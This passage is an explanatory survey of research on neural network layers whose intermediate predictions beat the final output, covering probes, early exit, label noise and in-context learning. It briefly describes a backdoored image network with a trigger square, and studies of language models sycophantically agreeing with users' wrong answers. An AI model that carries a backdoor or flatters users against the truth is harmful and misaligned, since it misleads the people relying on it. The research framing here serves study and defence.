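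*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* provides some independent support, using a VGG16 network that was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the ResNet18 above. With their visual tool, the researchers selected a group of test images whose neighbours disagreed with the network's prediction at every layer. For many of these images, especially cats, the k-NN predictions in the inner layers consistently matched the true class. The researchers suggest that the images lie near the network's decision boundary, or that the network has not learned them well enough.

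This selection is closer to what a user could do, because a user can see that the neighbours and the network disagree without knowing the true label. But the study doesn't report how many images the neighbours got right or how many they got wrong. The word "many" could describe a group in which switching to the neighbours' answer would add more errors than it corrected.

*Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a handwritten 9 that a network misclassified as a 5. At the third layer, its nearest neighbours were all 9s, but at the fourth they included 5s. A correctly classified 8 had only 8s as neighbours at both layers. The 9 was twice as far from its neighbours as the 8 was from its own at the third layer, and five times as far at the fourth. This example shows that an input can lose its uniformly correct neighbours between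 consecutive layers. One digit cannot establish how common this is.

### A fair test

A fair test would have to choose the images without using their labels and count the losses as well as the gains.

1. Set aside labelled validation images. Use them to choose the middle layer, k, and a rule for when to switch to that layer's answer.
2. Let the rule use only what a user can observe. For example, it might switch when the network's answer settles at position 8 or later and at least 60% of the neighbours at layer 4 share a different class.
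3. Apply the rule once to a separate test set, replacing the network's answer only where the rule says so.
4. Report the accuracy over the whole test set before and after the change, and repeat the test with several separately trained networks.
5. Run the same rule with a k-NN probe at the last hidden layer in place of layer 4, to check that any gain comes from the earlier layer.

The vote share in step 2 might help separate the two kinds of image that settle late. In the early layers, the true class received a moderate share of the votes for images like the ostriches, while both classes that the researchers followed received low shares for the other ambiguous images. These shares are averages over 100 images that the researchers selected using labels, so the separation may be much weaker across a full test set.

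If g is the number of images that only the middle layer gets right, b the number that only the network gets right, both counted among the images the rule selects, and N the size of the test set, the change in accuracy is

(g − b) / N.

Suppose the rule selects 300 of 10,000 test images. Only the middle layer is right on 110 of them, only the network is right on 90, and neither is right on the other 100. Switching to the middle layer for these images raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.15 points above. But if the two classifiers were equally good on these images, chance would typically produce a difference of about √(110 + 90) ≈ 14 images. The observed difference of 20 is not much larger, so one run on 10,000 images could not establish which classifier is better on them.

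Gong and colleagues have shown that sorting inputs this way is practical. Without using the true labels, they grouped the rows of their tables by the class predicted at three of the model's 24 layers and by how many times the prediction changed. The prediction reached its final class at an intermediate depth for 5.3% of rows and late for 5.8%, and it changed repeatedly for another 1.0%. A switching rule could be limited to groups like these.

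In *Money on the Table*, Delahunt, Mehanian and Kutz (2019) measured the effect of switching between classifiers over a whole test set. They kept a network's softmax answer when its score was high and used a second classifier when it was low. The second classifier pools information about how every output neuron responds to each class. This switch reduced the error on the whole test set by 6% to 23% without retraining the network. For a network that is wrong on 17% of images, a 6% reduction would lower the error rate by about one percentage point, seven times the gain from the 100 selected photographs. The second classifier works with the network's final scores, so a middle layer would have to beat this simpler alternative too.

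## Correct answers that later layers overturn

The 98% accuracy at layer 4 came from 100 selected photographs. Kaya and colleagues instead used whole test sets to measure how often a network reaches the right answer in an earlier layer but ends on a wrong one. They say a network is overthinking whenever it reaches a correct prediction before its last layer. The later layers only waste computation if the final output is also correct, but the overthinking is destructive if the final output is wrong.

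The word "overthinking" has since gained a second meaning, which concerns the length of a text rather than the layers of a network. *TERMINATOR* (2026) uses it for language models that keep considering alternatives in their written reasoning after they have reached the correct answer.

### Internal classifiers

Kaya and colleagues used four image networks: VGG-16, ResNet-56, a Wide ResNet and MobileNet. They attached six internal classifiers to each network, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total computation. Each classifier shrinks the grid from each filter to at most 4 × 4 numbers, then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers.

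The internal classifiers were trained in two ways. Frozen training updates only the internal classifiers, so the network's own predictions do not change. Joint training updates the network and its internal classifiers together from the start. It multiplies each internal classifier's loss by a factor that starts at 0.01 and grows to a value set by the classifier's position, about 0.15 for the earliest and 0.9 for the latest.

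Joint training gives better internal classifiers. On Tiny ImageNet, the best one in VGG-16 was right on 63.1% of images after joint training and 59.3% after frozen training. But joint training directly pushes the earlier layers to separate the classes, which ordinary training does not do, so only the frozen results apply to ordinary networks.

Like linear probes, internal classifiers learn from the labels which features matter. Unlike k-NN probes, they can therefore correctly classify a bird whose nearest neighbours are mostly aeroplanes. They also need fewer resources to run, because they don't use a bank of training images.

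### The 16-point gap

On Tiny ImageNet, the final classifier of the frozen VGG-16 is right on 59% of the test images, and at least one of the seven classifiers is right on 75%. In the table, each image counts toward the earliest classifier that gets it right. Both columns are percentages of the whole test set.

| Earliest correct classifier | All images | Images the network gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
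| Internal 1 | 24% | 3% |
| Internal 2 | 15% | 4% |
| Internal 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Internal 4 | 6% | 2% |
| Internal 5 | 8% | 3% |
| Internal 6 | 4% | 1% |
| Final | 4% | – |
| None | 25% | 25% |

The first six entries in the last column add up to the 16-point gap, which is spread over the whole depth of the network, with no single layer accounting for most of it. The first internal classifier contributes 3 points, or about 300 of the 10,000 test images. Kaya and colleagues found only 46 images that this classifier alone gets right. So for most of the 300, at least one later internal classifier is also right, and the network switches to a wrong answer after that.

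One of the 46 images shows a banana that the network classifies as ice cream. Heat maps of the parts that influenced each prediction show that the first internal classifier relies on the banana's overall shape and the final one on details such as its exposed top. Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant to the class. The heat maps fit this explanation but cover only a few chosen images.

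The share of images that at least one classifier labelled correctly exceeded the final accuracy by an average of 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet.

Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, found a similar pattern in MSDNet, a network that gives predictions at several depths, called exits. On CIFAR-100, its average accuracy rose at every exit, but 29% of test images went from a correct prediction to a wrong one at some point, although some of them recovered later. For one image, the probability of the true class was about 75% at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last. Every exit was wrong on 12.6% of the images, compared with 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 20.4% on ImageNet.

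### Several guesses against one

As an oracle gain, the 16 points overstate what a user could get, because several different guesses succeed more often than one. At least one internal classifier is right on 39% of the images that VGG-16 misclassifies (16 of 41 points). Suppose each of the six internal classifiers had only an 8% chance of being right on such an image, independently of the others. At least one would then be right on

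1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 39%

of the errors, the same share as in the experiment. But a user who took the answer of any one internal classifier on these images would be right only 8% of the time. Real internal classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so their individual success rates must be higher than 8%, but the 16 points do not reveal how much higher.

However, the internal classifiers do better than random guessing. With 200 classes, six random guesses would include the right one for only about 3% of the errors. The classifiers probably choose among a few plausible classes for each image, such as "banana" and "ice cream".

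The final classifier also ranks the plausible classes, so a fairer comparison would allow it several answers too. If the seven classifiers give m different answers for an image, the final classifier should count as correct when the true class is among its m highest scores. This is top-k accuracy with k set separately for each image. If the seven answers include only "banana" and "ice cream", for example, k would be two.

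If the final classifier did as well as the seven together under this rule, the middle layers would add no correct candidates that the final scores lack. Both figures would still be oracle results. Kaya and colleagues report only top-1 accuracy, so their figures don't show how much of the 16 points would remain.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, made a related comparison in four language models, using factual questions with 62 possible answers. As in the nearest-centre rule, Rana averaged the representations of questions that received the same answer, then ranked these averages by their distance from a new question's representation.

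Rana wanted to identify near misses, questions that a model answers wrongly but gets right when given four options. The right answer's rank in a middle layer separated near misses from other errors with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the model, and its rank in the final output did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.82. In these models, the final output still contained most of the middle layer's information about the runner-up. The same may be true of image networks, but that would need a separate test.

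Shrinking the gap is also a poor goal. Jazbec and colleagues tried two ways to make predictions more stable without retraining. One keeps the most confident answer so far, and the other multiplies the class scores from all exits so far. Both greatly reduced overthinking, but mainly because fewer images had a correct answer at any exit. On CIFAR-100, the share of images classified wrongly at every exit rose from 12.6% to 18.6% with the first method and to 16.4% with the second.

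### What early exit recovers

Kaya and colleagues also tested confidence-based early exit, a rule that can be applied without the true label. The network stops at the first internal classifier whose highest softmax probability exceeds a threshold and outputs that classifier's prediction. If no classifier does, the network outputs the most confident of the seven predictions.

On the frozen VGG-16, early exit raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 58.6% to 60.4% at the best threshold, recovering 1.8 of the 16 points. Using the sixth internal classifier for every image would give 59.3%, so choosing a layer for each image adds at most 1.1 points. A user who had to choose the threshold in advance might do slightly worse.

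Averaged over the four frozen networks, early exit recovers even less of the gap.

| Dataset | Gain if any correct classifier counts | Gain from early exit at its best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 points | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 points | 1.4 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 14 points | 0.9 points |

One reason is that internal classifiers have low confidence when they correctly classify an image that the final classifier gets wrong. Their confidence on these images averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. These images therefore tend to pass the exits where stopping would have given the correct answer.

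Early exit is more useful for saving computation. With half the computation, the jointly trained VGG-16 classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.1% for the original network. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a small MSDNet, which reached 71.81% accuracy with about half of its layers, compared with a reference accuracy of 71.64%. The paper attributes the small gain to destructive overthinking. The savings may be harder to get in recent language models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found no good balance between speed and accuracy, even with an exit rule that used advance information about how similar each layer's output was to the final one.

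Early exit recovered far more correct answers in a network that an attacker had tampered with. Kaya and colleagues used a VGG-16 with a backdoor, trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%. Early exit with a threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy on these images from 12% to 84%. The later layers made the same kind of error on nearly all of these images, and the earlier classifiers were confident enough for the network to stop before reaching those layers.

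### The confusion score

Since confidence misses many of these cases, Kaya and colleagues also measured how much the internal classifiers disagree with the final one. If pᵢ(x) is the list of class probabilities from internal classifier i and p(x) is the final list, the confusion score is

Σ ‖p(x) − pᵢ(x)‖₁, summed over the six internal classifiers,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose an internal classifier gives "banana" 0.8 and "ice cream" 0.2, and the final classifier gives them 0.3 and 0.7. This internal classifier then adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the score. The researchers rescale the total using its mean and standard deviation on the training images.

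For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the average confusion score was −0.29 when the final prediction was correct and 0.71 when it was wrong. Of the 4,135 misclassified images, 5.5% had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 24% had a higher softmax confidence than the average correct prediction.

This makes the confusion score look much better than confidence at detecting errors, but the comparison may be unfair, because a cut-off set at the average for correct predictions can flag a different share of them under each measure. Comparing the two at the same rate of false alarms would settle this. A high score can give a user reason not to rely on the network's answer, but it does not show which classifier is right.

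### Misleading examples in a prompt

Language models can also lose correct answers in their later layers. A user can show a model how to do a task by including solved examples in the prompt, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when these labels are wrong. In their main experiment, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. They tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt for most models.

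They read the middle layers with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's own output stage to an earlier layer. If h is the representation of the last token after some layer, the prediction at that layer is

softmax(W · LayerNorm(h)),

where LayerNorm rescales the representation and W is the matrix that the model normally uses to score every token after its last layer. The logit lens involves no training. Halawi and colleagues consider a correct reading more meaningful than a correct trained probe, because the layer must encode the answer in a form that the model's output stage can use.

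Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the examples were correct, but when they were wrong it rose until the middle layers and then fell. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy in the two cases diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The prediction at layer 16 was more accurate than the final output on all but one dataset.

The table gives the average accuracy of three models, with and without their late layers. The late layers are those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

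| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, no late layers | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, no late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a large and clear gain. A user could get this gain without knowing the answer to each question by always stopping GPT-J at layer 16. Doing so gains 10.3 points when the examples are wrong and loses 1.5 when they are correct, so it helps on average only if more than about 13% of prompts contain misleading examples.

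In GPT-J, most of the drop in accuracy comes from late attention heads, the parts of the late layers that copy information from earlier tokens. Removing only these heads raised accuracy on prompts with wrong examples to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the other parts of those layers gave 38.0%.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. They used a separate toy dataset to pick the five strongest such heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. Removing these five closed 38.9% of the gap between accuracy with correct examples and accuracy with wrong ones, averaged over the 14 datasets, and barely affected accuracy with correct examples. Removing five random heads had little effect.

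Some of the accuracy lost with swapped labels may come from the late layers correctly learning an odd rule. If every example calls a positive review "negative", the user may want the model to continue that way. But accuracy also fell when the labels were random or only half were correct, and those prompts have no consistent rule to follow. That drop was about half as large, and stopping at an earlier layer again beat using the full model.

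### Wrong answers with no right one before them

A wrong final answer may look like an overturned correct one even though the model never reached the correct answer on that prompt. Sycophantic answers, which agree with a user's mistaken opinion, are an example. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average.

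Using the logit lens, the researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B did not strongly favour either option in its first ten layers. From about layer 16, the model moved towards the correct answer if the prompt contained no opinion and towards the user's answer if it did. With an opinion in the prompt, it did not strongly prefer the correct answer at any layer, so stopping early would not have recovered such a preference. The researchers nevertheless describe the opinion as overriding what the model has learned.

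In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) intervened in the same model to test the order of events. They ran each question with and without the opinion, copied the last token's representation at one layer from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the correct answer returned. Copying began to have an effect at about layer 12, although the logit lens shows no clear answer until after layer 16. The opinion is therefore already represented when the model retrieves its answer. Removing a small set of early attention heads greatly reduced agreement with wrong opinions and had little effect on accuracy when no opinion was given.

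When the model had already answered correctly and the user replied only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one. Here the model does overturn a correct answer, but one it gave earlier in the conversation.

Late layers can also correct errors. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) used 278 pairs of short texts that differ in one detail, such as a negation. The models often leaned towards the wrong answer in the middle layers and corrected it in the late ones. When Deng switched off the contribution of the last 15% of layers in a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. But the new errors were concentrated in the third of items with the strongest lean towards the wrong answer, where 11% of predictions flipped, compared with none in the third with the weakest lean. A user who always preferred the middle layers would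 get such items wrong.

Deng also warns that the logit lens can mislead. In a Llama model, it measured a lean of 0.72 towards the wrong answer. When Deng inserted the middle-layer representations into a neutral prompt to see which answer they produced, the lean was only 0.023.

### Right answers that the model encodes but does not give

A model can also give a wrong answer while a trained probe still finds the right one in its representations. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) measured this in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, using linear probes that predict the correct option from a hidden layer. The table shows how much more accurate the probe was than the model's own answers.

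| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Gain from probe | Qwen2.5 7B | Gain from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 19.6 points | 58.8% | 21.3 points |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | 29.3 points | 83.2% | 9.3 points |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 32.6% | 4.1 points | 47.8% | 2.5 points |
| MMLU STEM (science questions) | 54.7% | 0.2 points | 65.2% | 0.2 points |
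| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | 0.2 points | 90.9% | 0.0 points |

Each of these accuracies comes from a single probe, which avoids counting several guesses. The gap is large for misconceptions and stereotypes but almost absent for ordinary science questions. It is also smaller in larger models. On TruthfulQA, it was 22 points in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 14 points in a 14-billion-parameter one.

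Part of the gap may come from what the probe learns about the benchmark. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the answer cannot be determined. On the two BBQ datasets, Llama chose this option 13–27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe can learn from labelled examples that this option is often right, so its correct answer may not be one that the model computed and later layers overturned. Probes trained on one benchmark also transferred poorly to most others.

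Park and colleagues then shifted the hidden representations to make the model's choice match the probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen improved only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%. Training the probes requires labelled questions, but the method doesn't need the answer to each new question, so a user could apply it. When Qwen wrote its own answers without seeing options, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%.

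Probes of the middle layers are not necessarily more accurate than probes of the last ones. On TruthfulQA, probe accuracy in Llama rose with depth and levelled off in the higher layers. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe at the final layer found the right answer in 74% of the cases where the model chose a wrong candidate. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), the wrong answer became fixed at 85–93% of depth in models that miscounted repeated tokens, but a probe could still read the true count well at the final layer of Llama-3.2-3B. In these cases, the correct answer remains in the representation, but the output stage does not use it.

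A probe may also work out the answer by itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes predicted the correct result of a calculation with over 90% accuracy even when the model's answer was wrong, but acknowledges that they may have read the original numbers from the representation and learned to do the arithmetic.

*Inside-Out* (2025) concludes that language models consistently encode more knowledge than they express when answering open questions about facts, and describes a model that ranks an answer perfectly but almost never produces it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), Ruscio and Thompson used stricter controls on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For questions that a model got wrong, they checked whether the first token of the right answer scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight decoys, all answers to other questions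 of the same kind.

The right answer beat all eight decoys in 23–42% of these failures with the logit lens and in 27–31% with a trained probe. A probe trained on random labels still picked it in 10–15%, so roughly half of the trained probe's successes exceed this baseline. The logit lens, a corrected version of it and the trained probe agreed that the answer was readable in only 10–16% of the failures. Beating eight decoys is also easier than beating every possible answer, including the wrong one the model gave.

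Ruscio and Thompson made the models produce the right first token in 83–92% of all failures by strengthening that token's signal at the output. This requires knowing the right answer in advance, and the full answer was still correct in only 31–38% of cases. Failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the others.

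## Networks trained on wrong labels

The backdoored network above gave wrong answers because an attacker had tampered with its training. Training labels can also be wrong at random. If a network trains until it fits such labels, a middle layer often classifies new images much better than the full network, and the advantage holds over whole test sets.

In experiments on label corruption, researchers assign random labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images. No general rule connects these images to their new labels, but a large network can still learn to give almost every training image its assigned label, which researchers call memorisation.

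### From the original class to the assigned one

Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained VGG16 on the altered dataset and applied k-NN probes to its layers. They plotted the probes' accuracy separately for training images with unchanged labels, mislabelled training images and test images. For the mislabelled images, they measured accuracy against both the assigned and the original labels.

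When a photograph of a bird is assigned the label "aeroplane", its representation in the earlier layers lies among those of other birds, and the probe predicts "bird". In later layers, it lies among those of training images labelled "aeroplane", and the probe predicts "aeroplane". Across all mislabelled images, accuracy on the original labels therefore rises and then falls, while accuracy on the assigned labels rises only late in the network.

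The network's own predictions change in the same order during training. It first classifies mislabelled images by their original class and only later learns the assigned labels. Its accuracy on new images peaks around the time this switch begins. Baldock and colleagues found many of the same features in the layer-by-layer curves, which came from five training runs. They give no figures for the gap between the best layer and the output.

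### Why a vote resists random labels

The probes count votes from the same corrupted labels that the network trained on. They can still recover the true class because random errors spread the wrong votes over all the classes, while the correct votes all go to the same one.

Suppose a share p of the labels are random draws from C classes, and all k neighbours of a new image truly belong to its class. The expected numbers of votes are

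true class: k(1 − p + p/C), each other class: kp/C.

For ten classes, 30 neighbours and 40% corruption, this gives the result in the earlier example, about 19 votes for the true class and one for each other class. At 80% corruption, the true class gets about 8 votes and each other class about 2. The true class still leads on average, but one of the other nine sometimes gets more votes by chance. The table shows how often the vote is right if the neighbours' labels are independent and ties are broken at random.

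| Neighbours | 40% corruption | 80% corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 28% |
| 5 | 91% | 42% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 88% |

These figures depend on two conditions, the first being that the errors are random. If annotators label most ostriches "deer", an ostrich's neighbours will mostly vote for "deer", and adding more ostriches will not help. Real datasets contain many such errors, so results for random errors may be too optimistic for them.

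The layer must also group images by their true class. Once a late layer has grouped the training images by their assigned labels, nearly all the neighbours of a new image have the same label, right or wrong. Suppose each new bird photograph lands in the same group as its most similar training photograph. At 40% corruption, that training photograph is labelled "bird" 64% of the time. The vote is then right 64% of the time whether k is 1 or 30, because all 30 neighbours have the same label and their errors can't cancel out.

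### The minimum-angle subspace probe

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy probes can recover from networks that have fitted corrupted labels. At each layer, their main probe describes each class by a subspace, which is a flat set of points through the origin, such as a line or a plane.

1. Pass the training images through the network and sort their representations by assigned label.
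2. For each class, add the negative of every representation, so that the points are centred on the origin.
3. Apply principal component analysis to these points and keep enough of the leading directions to account for 99% of the variance. They span the subspace for that class.
4. Project the representation of a new image onto each subspace and measure the angle between the representation and its projection.
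5. Predict the class with the smallest angle.

For example, suppose a new image has the representation (3, 4, 1). If the "bird" subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, the projection is (3, 4, 0) and the angle is about 11°. If the "aeroplane" subspace is the plane of the last two, the projection is (0, 4, 1) and the angle is about 36°. The probe predicts "bird" because its angle is smaller.

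This probe pools many labels, as a vote does. Each subspace depends on all the training images with one assigned label, so a few mislabelled images have little effect on its main directions. The researchers also tried keeping fewer directions, and a single direction per class often did better than the 99% version for handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. They say the reasons for the probe's success are still largely unclear.

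### How much accuracy the probes recover

Ketha and Ramaswamy tested eight combinations of network and dataset, with three training runs each. Each run continued until the network fitted at least 99% of its training labels or had made 500 passes through the training set. They used no early stopping, dropout or similar protection against overfitting, so their networks were less accurate than normal ones.

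The table gives test accuracy on true labels at two levels of corruption. "Best probe" is the subspace probe at the layer where it was most accurate, and the relative gain is its improvement over the network as a percentage of the network's accuracy.

| Network and data | Network, 40% | Best probe, 40% | Relative gain | Network, 80% | Best probe, 80% | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
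| Fully connected, digits | 73.3% | 96.5% | 32% | 32.1% | 83.4% | 160% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 40.4% | 50.2% | 24% | 19.7% | 32.4% | 65% |
| Convolutional, digits | 69.4% | 95.2% | 37% | 28.3% | 85.2% | 201% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 61.4% | 81.9% | 33% | 25.6% | 73.9% | 189% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 49.0% | 6% | 18.3% | 29.3% | 60% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 31.4% | 53% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 45% |
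| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 5.4% | 8.4% | 53% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 14% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.5% | 62.0% | 20% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 119% |

Across corruption levels of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the probe of at least one layer scored higher than the whole network in 31 of the 32 cases. The exception was ResNet-18 at 20% corruption, where the best probe scored 67.1% and the network scored 67.4%.

Relative gains can mislead. At 40% corruption, AlexNet's relative gain is 53% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but this is 11 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 3 on Tiny ImageNet. At 80% corruption, its relative gain of 14% on Tiny ImageNet is a tenth of a percentage point. The recovery on digits and clothing is large in both relative and absolute terms.

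At 80% corruption, the convolutional network for digits was right 28.3% of the time, close to the 28% expected from copying the label of one training image of the same class. At 60%, the figures were 47.1% and 46%. These results fit the idea that the output repeats individual labels while the probe combines many, but they don't prove it, and at lower corruption the network did several points better than copying would predict.

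Choosing the best layer required the test labels, which makes the probe's scores somewhat optimistic. A user could choose the layer on a small validation set with correct labels, as the researchers did in a later part of the study. Even corrupted labels could work if the validation images were not in the training set. If a probe has true accuracy a, its expected accuracy on the corrupted labels is

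(1 − p)a + p/C,

since it matches the true labels with probability a and the random ones with probability 1/C. A higher a always gives a higher score, so with enough images the ranking of the layers is the same.

Stopping training early is a simpler remedy. For part of their study, Ketha and Ramaswamy compared the probe with the network at its most accurate point in training. On digits, the network at that point stayed above 90% accuracy at 80% label corruption, compared with 83.4% for the best probe. On Fashion-MNIST, the probe came close to the network's best accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 the probe did better at corruption levels below 60%. Much of the probe's advantage over the fully trained network therefore comes from training the network for too long.

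### k-NN and four other probes

The researchers ran five other probes on the same layers: k-NN with k = 5 and cosine distance, logistic regression, the nearest class mean, and linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, which fit a normal distribution to each class. Overall accuracy was broadly similar, and no probe was consistently best across corruption levels, so the effect doesn't depend on the subspace method.

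Five neighbours is a small number for this task. In the vote table above, a vote among five neighbours is right less than half as often as a vote among 30 at 80% corruption. A larger k might have put k-NN ahead in some layers. The subspace probe also took less computation than k-NN, but more than logistic regression or the nearest class mean.

### Correcting the training labels

A probe that can recover the true class of a new image might also find the wrong labels in the training set. Ketha and Ramaswamy relabelled the training images with the classes predicted by the best layer's subspace probe, then continued training the network on the new labels.

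This worked well in some networks and hardly at all in others. At 40% corruption, the probe on the convolutional network for digits corrected 91% of the wrong labels and changed only 1% of the correct ones. On AlexNet with CIFAR-100, it corrected 0.4% of the wrong labels, although the best probe was 11 points more accurate than the network on test images. Retraining raised test accuracy for the three convolutional networks and for the fully connected network on digits, but raised it little for AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

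The reason is probably similar to the problem of an image voting for itself in its own bank. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and a subspace that accounts for 99% of their variance can pass very close to all of them. Even a mislabelled image can then have a very small angle to the subspace of its assigned class. A probe that works well on new images may therefore fail to clean the data it was built from.

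### When the gap opens

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, repeated the measurements at many points during training on seven of the eight combinations, leaving out AlexNet on CIFAR-100. In most networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's accuracy rose together until the network reached its early peak. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as the network learned the wrong labels. The probe's accuracy at the best layers usually fell less and levelled off higher.

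The gap in the finished network is therefore mainly due to the output getting worse, not to the layers still learning better features that the output fails to use. By the end of training, the accuracy of the best probes has usually fallen from its peak too.

ResNet-18 behaved differently. The researchers probed it just before its first residual block and after each group of blocks. At the two earliest positions, the subspace probe was already accurate before training, when the network's weights were random. At higher corruption levels, it was more accurate on the untrained network than the full network was at any point in training. During training, the probe's accuracy stayed almost flat at the first position and rose slightly at the second.

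A middle layer can thus classify better than the full network without having learned anything. The untrained layer only transforms the images at random, and the probe classifies them by pooling the corrupted labels. These two positions each have 16,384 coordinates, the most of any probed in this network, and the researchers suggest that the large number may help.

The researchers also ran the probe on untrained copies of the other networks. At low corruption, the trained version was better in every combination when each was measured at its best layer. At high corruption, the untrained version was better in four cases: AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 60% and 80%, and both fully connected networks at 80%. One of these is the fully connected network on digits. The probe's 51-point gain over that trained network is among the largest in the table above, but it is not evidence that training produced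 the features behind it.

Training on wrong labels can still organise images by their true class. The 2025 study tested this by training networks on corrupted labels, then rebuilding the subspaces with the true training labels. In every network tested, the probe did better on at least one trained layer than on an untrained copy. When all the training labels were random, the fully connected network classified digits at chance level, but a probe of its last hidden layer, built with the true labels, classified 95% of test images correctly. A user who had only the corrupted labels could not build this probe.

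### A linear probe and an edit to the weights

The subspace probe is not linear. If p₁ᶜ, p₂ᶜ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace of class c, the smallest angle belongs to the class with the largest value of

(h · p₁ᶜ)² + (h · p₂ᶜ)² + …

This is a quadratic function of the representation h. In the example above, the values are 25 for "bird" and 17 for "aeroplane". A quadratic probe can use information that the network's last step cannot, because that step is a weighted sum.

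Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore built a linear probe with one vector per class. Each vector is the first principal component of the representations of examples assigned that class's label, with its direction reversed if the mean of those representations projects onto it negatively. To classify an input, the probe projects its representation onto each vector and picks the class with the largest projection.

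This linear probe was often more accurate than the subspace probe, especially when many labels were corrupted, but much less accurate in the early layers of ResNet-18. Late in training at high corruption, it almost always beat logistic regression. The accuracy of logistic regression, which is also linear, fell along with the network's at some layers. The researchers suggest this is because logistic regression directly minimises its errors on the corrupted labels, as the network does, whereas the other two probes only summarise each class.

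The linear probe at the last hidden layer can also replace the network's output layer. Replacing each class's output weights with the probe's vector for that class, and setting the offsets to zero, makes the network give the same predictions as the probe. This requires no further training and no correct labels.

The edit immediately raised test accuracy in most of the networks when applied late in training. The researchers also applied it after 40 passes through the training data, then continued ordinary training on the corrupted labels for another 60. The networks often lost much of the gain, although the convolutional networks for digits and clothing kept most of it at low and moderate corruption.

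The edit also helps separate the effect of changing the layer from that of changing the classifier. Where it works, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations can still recover the true class, and the network's accuracy improves without using a middle layer.

In ResNet-18, the edit didn't help, and at lower corruption levels it made the network worse. No probe at its later layers did better than the full network, so the gain depended on going back to an earlier layer. But ResNet-18 is also the network whose earliest layers did well before training. Neither study tested transformers.

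### Evidence that late layers memorise

The k-NN curves of Baldock and colleagues suggest that early layers learn general features and late layers memorise. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*. They randomised up to 100% of the labels. Their main results are for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, and they found similar results for AlexNet and ResNet-18.

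Their measure, manifold capacity, is based on how easily flat boundaries can separate whole classes. If P classes in an N-dimensional space are split at random into two groups, the capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can still separate the two groups for most such splits. It is high if each class forms a small, compact cluster. They used 50 images per class, which makes the lowest possible value 0.04.

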